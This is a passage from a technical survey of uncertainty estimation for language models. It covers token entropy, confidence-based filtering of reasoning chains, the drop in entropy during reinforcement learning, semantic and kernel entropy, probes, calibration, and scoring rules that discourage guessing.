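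In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how well entropy over different parts of a response correlated with accuracy on three sets of maths problems. Low entropy in the last part of a response correlated with accuracy much more strongly than low entropy in the first part, but low entropy in the final answer's tokens alone correlated only weakly. The weak correlation fits the idea that the answer's tokens come too late to reflect the model's uncertainty. The paper's introduction describes these tokens as especially informative, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

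### Where reasoning branches

Wang and colleagues computed token entropy to find out where in its reasoning a model is uncertain. They had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, answer problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Of the more than a million tokens they measured, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, close to the value for an even choice between two tokens.

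The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because". The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because different choices there lead to different lines of reasoning. They tested this by changing the temperature separately at forking tokens and at other tokens. Lowering it at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at forking tokens gave much better results than raising it at other tokens, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense.

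They then ran RLVR while updating the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this performed about the same as training on every token. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it gave higher accuracy than training on every token, by 5.21 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 4.79 on AIME 2025. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.71 and 11.04 points. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

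These experiments explain why averaging entropy over a long response dilutes the measure, since most of the tokens have low entropy. But high entropy at a fork does not necessarily indicate uncertainty about the answer, because the model may be assigning similar probabilities to an algebraic and a geometric method that lead to the same result.

In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's certainty about the next token dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The drop had the same shape in correct and incorrect responses, but incorrect responses contained more of these words. They had 6.7 per thousand tokens versus 5.8 on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, and 7.7 versus 6.9 on the easier GSM8K. A drop at a single such word is therefore almost useless for judging whether a response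 is correct, though the frequency of these words may help a little.

### Filtering reasoning by token confidence

A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many chains of reasoning for one question and take a majority vote on their answers. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use token probabilities to remove weak chains before the vote. Their method, DeepConf, needs no training. It gives each position a score that they call token confidence:

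token confidence = −(average of log p over the k most likely tokens)

Despite its name, this score isn't a probability and has no upper limit. It rises when the distribution is concentrated, because the less likely candidates then have very small probabilities, whose logarithms are large negative numbers. With only two candidates, it compares with entropy as follows.

| Probabilities | Entropy | Token confidence (k = 2) |
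|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.204 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 2.308 |

DeepConf averages this score over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens, so that a stretch of poor reasoning isn't averaged out over a long chain. A chain's overall score is the score of its lowest window, the mean score of its lowest 10% of windows, or the mean score of its last 2,048 tokens, which Fu and colleagues call tail confidence. DeepConf keeps the best-scoring 10% or 90% of chains and weights their votes by this overall score.

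The table shows accuracy with 512 chains per question. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Model and test | One chain (%) | Majority vote (%) | Vote among top 10% by tail confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
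| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

The best-known result, 99.9% on AIME 2025, is a gain of less than one problem over majority voting, because the test has only 30 problems. DeepSeek-8B's gain on HMMT is about four problems out of 30. In the last row, filtering made the result worse, which Fu and colleagues attribute to overconfidence on problems the model got wrong. If the wrong chains are the confident ones, keeping only the top 10% removes the correct votes.

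Almost all the benefit comes from discarding chains. When Fu and colleagues kept all 512 chains and only weighted the votes by average token confidence, accuracy never differed from a plain majority vote by more than 0.4 percentage points.

DeepConf can also stop a chain early when the score of its current window drops below a threshold set from 16 complete chains. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the stricter version generated 84.7% fewer tokens than majority voting and had an accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for majority voting. Part of this reduction in tokens comes from a separate rule that stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote.

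Mallappa tested whether the score measures anything beyond the length of a chain. Length is a natural baseline because shorter chains are more often correct. Mallappa used 16 chains for each of 500 problems and calculated AUROC only between correct and incorrect chains for the same problem, so that differences in difficulty between problems could not affect the result.

| Score used to rank chains | MATH500 | GSM8K |
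|---|---|---|
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window of token confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than chance. The score probably depended on length because a longer chain has more windows, and the lowest of many values tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. To check this, Mallappa followed individual MATH500 chains as they grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. The lowest window fell by 0.74 on average, but by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same chains. In the original order, token confidence drifts up and down too slowly for an average over 2,048 tokens to smooth out.

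Mallappa used one small model and fairly easy problems, and many chains were shorter than a single window. Fu and colleagues used larger models, harder problems and up to 512 chains, so the negative result may not carry over to their setting. But they mainly compared DeepConf with majority voting, which leaves open whether keeping the shortest chains would have worked as well. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested DeepConf-type scores with 128 chains per question. These scores barely changed the vote's result, except when the filter kept only 10% of the chains, and aggressive filtering worked less well than in the original experiments. The paper suggests that this depends on the number of chains. Keeping 10% leaves about 51 votes with 512 chains but only about 13 with 128.

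### Entropy falls during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the token probabilities used to compute all these scores. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding problems, without doing anything to keep entropy up. Average token entropy fell steeply at first, then kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the drop and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

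Accuracy on validation problems, R, followed a simple curve:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, for example, accuracy is 40% at an entropy of 0.693 and reaches its maximum of 60% at an entropy of 0. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted final accuracy with an average error of 0.5% on maths and 1.9% on code. They caution that the relationship may not be universal, because some studies with other models or training data found different patterns.

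They also derive why entropy falls. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and converts these scores into probabilities. For a small update,

change in entropy ≈ −covariance(log p, change in logit)

In policy-gradient methods, the change in a token's logit is proportional to its advantage. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Rewarding the first might move them to 0.95 and 0.05, which lowers the entropy from 0.325 to 0.199. Rewarding the second might instead move them to 0.8 and 0.2, which raises the entropy to 0.500. Entropy therefore falls when the rewarded tokens are ones the model already favours.

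Cui and colleagues found that this covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. It was highest at the start, which they take as a sign that the model's confidence was well calibrated at that point. If so, the same relationship that makes token probabilities informative about correctness also drives them towards certainty. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, also describes a feedback loop. A model with lower entropy tries fewer new approaches, so it finds fewer new successes, and training then reinforces an even narrower set of responses.

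Cui and colleagues propose two remedies. Clip-Cov skips the update for a small random selection of tokens with positive covariance, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. Their results appear in verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the software they built on. KL-Cov raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

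Later comparisons cast doubt on whether higher entropy is generally better. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), training methods ranked differently by accuracy than by entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still reached 71.0% on MATH500 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 77.2% for the best method. In a run with Clip-Cov, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its responses grew until they hit the length limit.

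Entropy also depends on training settings unrelated to what a model knows. One is clipping, which limits how much GRPO can change a token's probability. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 made entropy rise instead of fall. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipping affects entropy even when the rewards are random and so contain no information about correctness. An entropy threshold that marks doubtful answers in one model therefore can't simply be reused after further training or in another model.

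Wang and colleagues found that, after 1,360 steps of RLVR, about 87% of the positions with the highest entropy in a response were the same as in the base model. Training mainly changed how high the entropy was at those positions. This overlap doesn't show whether the model's entropy still separates right answers from wrong ones.

Jin and colleagues tested that separation more directly by comparing the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally assigned higher probabilities to correct responses. After GRPO, both correct and incorrect responses were more probable, and the gap between them was narrower. They then added an entropy term to the training objective. Penalising entropy made responses even more probable and narrowed the gap further, while rewarding it reduced both effects.

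A term that lowers entropy must also raise the average log-probability, because the expected log-probability of a sampled token is minus the entropy. The narrowing gap is better evidence that lower entropy harms the score, because it does not follow automatically from the definitions. Jin and colleagues report neither ECE nor AUROC for this comparison, so the size of the harm is unclear.

Preventing the fall in entropy did not reduce accuracy in these experiments. When entropy was rewarded only while it was below its level before training, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than with ordinary GRPO.

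### Rewarding low entropy

Some methods lower entropy on purpose. RENT, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, samples several responses to a question and gives each a reward equal to minus its mean token entropy. This reinforces the responses in which the model was most certain, without using reference answers.

They compared it with a reward for putting the answer in the required format, and with TTRL, which rewards agreement with the majority answer. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AMC is another mathematics competition, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

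| Test | Before training (%) | Format reward (%) | Majority reward (%) | RENT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.0 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 90.0 |
| MATH500 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 13.9 | 17.2 | 27.0 |
| GPQA | 34.2 | 35.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 |

Formatting explains the whole gain on GSM8K and roughly half of the gains on AMC and GPQA, but only about a fifth of those on MATH500 and AIME. On AIME, RENT's advantage over the format reward is about four problems out of 30. On every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, though without seeing the answers. The results therefore mostly show that a model can improve on a fixed set of questions by becoming more certain about them. GSM8K has separate training questions, and it gives mixed evidence on whether the improvement extends to new questions. RENT did slightly worse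 there than the format reward for this model, but much better for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (64.5% against 28.0%).

Rewarding low entropy can improve accuracy but make entropy less useful as an uncertainty score. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on one question and 0.4 on another, with the rest on a single wrong answer each time. The entropies are 0.50 and 0.67, so the score is correctly higher for the question the model is more likely to get wrong. Training for low entropy shifts probability towards the most probable answer, until the model almost always gets the first question right and the second one wrong. Accuracy across a test improves if the most probable answers are correct often enough, but the entropy is now close to 0 on both questions and no longer shows which answer to check.

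Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that errors in calibration can make RENT "fail catastrophically" and that using it without safeguards could be dangerous. They also describe the model as "well-calibrated overall", because accuracy and confidence rose together during training. This is weak evidence, because both would also rise in a model that became more overconfident, such as one whose confidence went from 0.6 to 0.99 while its accuracy went from 50% to 60%. The closest measurement comes from Jin and colleagues, who found that rewarding low entropy alongside correct answers narrowed the gap between right and wrong responses.

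Two other methods from 2025 use similar signals. Intuitor, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards self-certainty, a measure of how far the model's token distributions are from uniform. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, by Agarwal and colleagues, lowers entropy through fine-tuning on a model's own responses, through reinforcement learning, or by adjusting the logits during generation. Neither signal depends on whether an answer is correct, so both methods share RENT's basic weakness.

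Accuracy can also rise when training increases entropy. Tianle Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an experiment that rewarded high entropy but not correct answers, and improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500 by 27.4%. Several of the models that improved under RENT are from the same family. If raising and lowering entropy can both improve accuracy, some of the gain probably comes from bringing out abilities or answer formats the model already had, and an improvement under RENT is not by itself evidence that the model's certainty was a good guide to correctness.

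## Entropy over the meanings of sampled answers

Token entropy counts differences in wording as if they were differences in answer. Semantic entropy, introduced by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) in *Semantic Uncertainty*, avoids this by grouping sampled answers by meaning before computing entropy. It requires no graded answers or further training of the language model.

The language model answers the same question several times, and a second model sorts the answers into groups that mean the same. The probabilities of the groups then give the entropy:

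semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of p(group) × log p(group))

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three texts is 0.94 nats. The first two answers mean the same thing, so their probabilities add up to 0.9, and the entropy over meanings, or semantic entropy, is 0.33 nats. If the second answer had been "Rome", all three answers would differ in meaning and the semantic entropy would also be 0.94 nats.

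To decide whether two answers mean the same thing, Kuhn and colleagues check whether each entails the other, i.e. must be true if the other is. They use DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. They give it the question with each answer, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement. When checked against 300 hand-labelled answers, DeBERTa was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

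A group's probability can be calculated by summing the probabilities of its answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also tried using the group's share of the samples, which performed about as well and doesn't require access to token probabilities. The estimator printed by Kuhn and colleagues averages −log p over the groups without weighting them by probability. For groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20, while the weighted average is 0.33, so raw scores from different papers may not be comparable.

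### The original tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of openly available pretrained models, sampling ten answers per question. For the largest model they used, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. The model's answers had 3.89 different meanings on average for TriviaQA questions it got wrong, and 1.89 for those it got right. Counting the meanings had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA. A sampling temperature of 0.5 worked best. At lower temperatures the samples varied too little, and at higher ones they were less accurate.

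Farquhar and colleagues narrowed the aim to confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily between samples. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper on a related method, links confabulation to training that rewards fluent answers over declining to answer.

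They tested 30 combinations of question sets and post-trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

P(True) is the probability of "True" that Kadavath and colleagues used as confidence, here measured with other sampled answers in the prompt.

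Longer texts need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

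### From groups to degrees of similarity

Sorting answers into groups treats any two answers as either the same in meaning or different, even when they partly agree. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2 Chat 70B was uncertain only about how precise to be. Its sampled answers about the launch of BSkyB's digital service included "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the method put them in separate groups. Three samples split this way have an entropy of 0.64, the same as if the model had given two contradictory dates.

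Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) replaced the groups with degrees of similarity in *Kernel Language Entropy*. Their method starts from a matrix K that lists the similarity of every pair of samples, with 1 for a sample compared with itself. Dividing K by the number of samples, n, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, provided the similarity measure meets a standard mathematical condition (it must be positive semidefinite). Each eigenvalue, written λ, can be read as the weight of one independent direction of meaning among the samples. The von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics, treats these weights like probabilities:

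H = −(sum over eigenvalues of λ × log λ)

Suppose three of four samples agree, and the fourth has similarity s to each of them. In K, all pairs among the first three have similarity 1, and all pairs of one of them with the fourth have similarity s. Two eigenvalues of K/4 are 0 because three of the matrix's rows are identical. The other two are

λ = 0.5 ± 0.25 × √(1 + 3s²)

| Similarity between the two meanings | Eigenvalues | Entropy (nats) |
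|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.455 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 and 0.04 | 0.158 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

At similarity 0, the result equals the semantic entropy of two groups with shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any grouping, some similarity matrix gives the same entropy. Intermediate similarities can also represent distinctions that are lost in grouping.

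They get the similarities from an entailment model. For each pair of answers, and in each direction, entailment counts as 1, a neutral verdict as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. The two numbers are then added to give the strength of the link between the answers. A formula called the heat kernel turns the whole network of links into similarities, so that two answers can become similar through a third that resembles both. A setting t controls how far similarity spreads. With only two answers, the formula reduces to

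similarity = tanh(t × link strength)

If "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but the reverse is neutral, the link between the two answers has strength 1.5, which gives a similarity of 0.64 at t = 0.5. Two answers that entail each other have a link of strength 2 and a similarity of 0.76 at the same t. Because this similarity is below 1, the entropy can be above 0 even when all the answers agree. A larger t lowers the entropy of the same samples.

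Nikitin and colleagues compared the methods on 60 combinations of models and question sets, and theirs won significantly more often than each of the others. For Llama 2 70B Chat, it raised AUROC over semantic entropy from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.62 to 0.76 on SVAMP, a set of maths word problems. But P(True) also beat semantic entropy with this model on four of the five question sets, and came within 0.02 of the new method on those four, whereas in the earlier tests semantic entropy had beaten P(True) by a large margin on average. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so semantic entropy's advantage may hold mainly for smaller models.

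### Separating ambiguity from missing knowledge

Samples can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking who has won the most World Series in baseball. "Who" could refer to a team or a player, so a model that knows both answers may still alternate between the New York Yankees and Yogi Berra.

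Their method, Spectral Uncertainty, first has another model, GPT-4o, write clarified versions of the question. The model under test answers each version several times. An embedding model turns every answer into a list of numbers, and the distances between these lists determine the similarities. The method then computes the von Neumann entropy of the answers to each version separately, and of all answers together:

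total entropy = average entropy within each version + remainder

Walha and colleagues call the average within versions epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to gaps in the model's knowledge. They call the remainder aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to ambiguity in the question.

Suppose the model always answers the team version with the Yankees and the player version with Berra, and the two answers have similarity 0. The entropy within each version is 0 and the total is 0.693, all of it due to ambiguity. If the model instead answered the player version with two different players equally often, the total would rise to 1.040. The average entropy within versions would be half of 0.693, or 0.347, and the part due to ambiguity would still be 0.693.

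These labels aren't standard. In the usual decomposition, researchers compare several versions of a model and treat disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty and the spread within each version as aleatoric. Walha and colleagues, following Hou and colleagues, vary the question instead of the model, which reverses the labels. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), by contrast, describes semantic entropy as aleatoric. So when a model answers a clear question in several ways, its uncertainty can be classed as epistemic in one paper and aleatoric in another.

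Walha and colleagues tested whether the remainder identifies ambiguous questions. With Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the remainder's AUROC was 0.69 on AmbigQA, which contains real ambiguous questions, and 0.86 on AmbigInst, which contains synthetic instructions. With Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 0.60 and 0.86. Semantic entropy, which was not designed for this task, had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.61.

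GPT-4o's own judgement may explain part of this success. GPT-4o is prompted to write only one version if the question is clear, which makes the remainder 0 whatever the model under test answers. The comparison has no baseline that uses GPT-4o's judgement alone, so it's hard to tell how much the sampled answers add.

### Results on newer models

Walha and colleagues also tested how well the total entropy predicts wrong answers. Their test provides a 2025 measurement of semantic entropy on newer models than the original tests used. They took 300 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the second of which is a set of real Google searches. Since these tests weren't about ambiguity, GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each question with the same meaning. The table also includes Hou and colleagues' input clarification ensembling, which samples answers to the same rewordings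 but sorts them into groups.

| Method (AUROC) | Answers per question | TriviaQA, Phi-4 | TriviaQA, Llama 4 | Natural Questions, Phi-4 | Natural Questions, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Kernel language entropy | 10 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Input clarification ensembling | 50 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Spectral Uncertainty | 50 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

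Semantic entropy still works on these models, though clearly less well on Llama 4 than on Phi-4. Spectral Uncertainty has the best or nearly the best result in every column, but its developers ran the test and gave it five times as many answers as semantic entropy. On TriviaQA with Llama 4, input clarification ensembling achieves most of Spectral Uncertainty's gain over semantic entropy, even though it groups answers instead of using graded similarity. On Natural Questions, the two methods that reword the question are practically tied. Rewording the question and drawing more answers therefore seem to help more than graded similarity does, at least for predicting errors.

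A plausible reason is that a post-trained model may repeat the same wrong answer to one wording of a question but answer another wording differently. Sampling ten answers to the original wording would not reveal that instability.

### What the scores cost and what they miss

Walha and colleagues timed the methods with Phi-4 on 50 AmbigQA questions. Semantic entropy took 4.2 seconds per question, kernel language entropy 6.0 and Spectral Uncertainty 31.9. With 57 answers per question, the average number that Spectral Uncertainty used, semantic entropy took 48.8 seconds and kernel language entropy 187.6. Their times rose this much because both methods compare pairs of answers, and ten answers form 45 pairs while 57 form 1,596. The additional answers improved the two methods' AUROC for detecting ambiguity by less than 0.02.

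Even ten samples can miss an alternative answer. If a model gives a second answer 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that it won't appear in ten samples. The measured entropy may then be 0 even though the true entropy is about 0.2.

The result also depends on the model that compares the answers. An embedding model would probably give "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" a high similarity score because they differ by one letter, though only one is correct. Graded similarity would then hide the kind of disagreement that semantic entropy was meant to detect. An entailment model is more likely to detect the contradiction.

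Walha and colleagues had to adjust for a related problem on AmbigInst. Many of its tasks ask the model to sort a list without saying how, so different answers contain the same words in a different order and have similar embeddings. Their similarity measure is a radial basis function, which in its usual form is

similarity = exp(−γ × distance²)

They set γ to 100 for AmbigInst and to 1 for the other question sets. At a distance of 0.4, raising γ from 1 to 100 lowers the similarity from 0.85 to almost 0. In the example with four samples, the entropy would rise from 0.21 to 0.56 with the same answers. Someone applying the method to a new kind of task would have to choose γ again.

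Like token entropy, these scores aren't probabilities. When samples are grouped by meaning, the highest possible entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of samples, which is 1.39 for four samples and 2.30 for ten. Jenane and colleagues therefore apply Platt scaling to the scores before using them as training targets.

These scores also share the main weakness of other agreement measures, since an answer repeated in every sample has an entropy of 0 even if it is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help with consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

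### Predicting semantic entropy from a single pass

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the semantic entropy of a question is high or low. The method needs repeated sampling only to create the training data, which doesn't require known correct answers. For each training question, the researchers record the model's activations for one answer, then sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their semantic entropy. They label these entropies high or low, using the threshold that keeps the values within each class as close together as possible.

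The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 for short answers. They worked nearly as well on the activations just before the model began to answer, so a system could decline a question or look it up without generating anything. But some of the highest AUROCs may be misleading. BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because few answers are possible. A probe can do well on BioASQ just by recognising the type of question.

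A further experiment gives better evidence that the probes detect uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues paired each TriviaQA question with a passage containing the answer. The accuracy of Llama 2 7B rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell, although its training data had included no such passages.

These probes predicted wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. On datasets left out of training, their AUROC averaged 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. A probe trained on correctness may also learn which topics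 the model answers well in the training set, which helps little on other topics.

The probes remained less accurate than methods that sample ten answers. They also share the main weakness of semantic entropy, since even a perfect probe would predict low entropy for an error the model always repeats.

### Whether the shares of sampled meanings are calibrated

The simpler measure of agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer, can stay the same while the entropy changes. If six of ten answers agree, the semantic entropy is 0.67 when the other four agree with one another and 1.23 when they all differ. The share is already on a probability scale, so one can measure its calibration without fitting a curve first.

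Nakkiran and colleagues did this in more than 650 experiments, sampling 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The models had from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, and answered trivia and maths questions in a word, in a sentence or after step-by-step reasoning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

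It is surprising that base models are well calibrated, because pretraining only penalises errors in predicting tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to its most likely meaning but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probabilities of all wordings of that meaning until they added up to 0.6 would reduce the model's average penalty, just as moving a single token's probability closer to its true frequency does. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its penalty. They also assume that pretraining makes these adjustments when they are easy to learn, for which they have only partial theoretical support.

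To make the adjustment, the model needs to predict from the first token how likely its answer is to have each meaning. This is plausible when the question asks for the capital of France, but much harder for a maths problem that takes many steps. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. On GSM8K, models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated.

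Base models that reasoned step by step about maths were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always correct, but it often had only a modest share of the samples. For example, if 60% of the chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the rest contain various mistakes, the confidence is only 0.6 even though the most common answer is right. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on harder maths problems. A single correction for overconfidence would therefore make some of these results worse.

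The abstract says that reinforcement learning "systematically" breaks calibration, which is stronger than the experiments justify. The most direct comparison covers only Mistral-7B and two versions derived from it. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that was also trained with DPO. This agrees with the results of Xie and colleagues, but it doesn't show how GRPO with a correctness reward would affect calibration.

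Samples from a post-trained model can still be useful for ranking answers even if the model is poorly calibrated. The models that Farquhar and colleagues tested were all post-trained, and semantic entropy still had an average AUROC of 0.79. The best temperature for ranking may also differ from the best one for calibration. Kuhn and colleagues got their best ranking at 0.5, but a model whose shares were calibrated at temperature 1 would look overconfident at 0.5, because lowering the temperature shifts samples towards the answers it already gives most often.

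## Which rewards make honest confidence the best policy

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence, instead of calculating entropy from its samples. The model will report its confidence honestly only if doing so earns the highest reward. The usual reward depends on whether the answer is correct, whatever confidence the model states, and it discourages the model from admitting that it doesn't know.

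### Guessing and abstaining

Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has no idea when someone's birthday is, guessing a random date has an expected score of 1/365. In general, a guess with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this helps explain why models still make up facts after post-training. Developers choose training data, algorithms and finished models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks count an abstention as a wrong answer. Their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks, nine of which graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

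OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a leaderboard sorted by accuracy would rank o4-mini higher.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. They choose a threshold t and set the scores as follows:

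correct = 1, "I don't know" = 0, wrong = −t ÷ (1 − t)

A guess then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t), which simplifies to

expected score of a guess = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so a model scores best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. Giving a credit of t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

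Penalties of this kind have a long history. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, models can't adapt to it, so a cautious model does best under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can be best at every penalty level by abstaining more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini once the prompt states the rubric.

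One simple way to reduce made-up answers is to have a model answer each question twice and abstain if it judges the two answers inconsistent. In a test on SimpleQA questions, this reduced errors in all four frontier models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Pretraining could also penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong token. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, co-author Santosh Vempala mentions this option but warns that it might have other undesirable effects.

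Whether a model answers at a threshold t shows only whether its confidence is above or below t. Learning that the confidence is 0.6 would require asking the same question at many thresholds. Having the model state its confidence as a number and scoring that number is simpler.

### Scoring a stated probability

Whether stating the true probability is the best policy depends on how the score penalises errors. Let c be the stated confidence and p the actual chance that the answer is correct. The Brier score penalises the squared error, which is (1 − c)² for a correct answer and c² for a wrong one. On average, the penalty is

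p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c² = (c − p)² + p × (1 − p)

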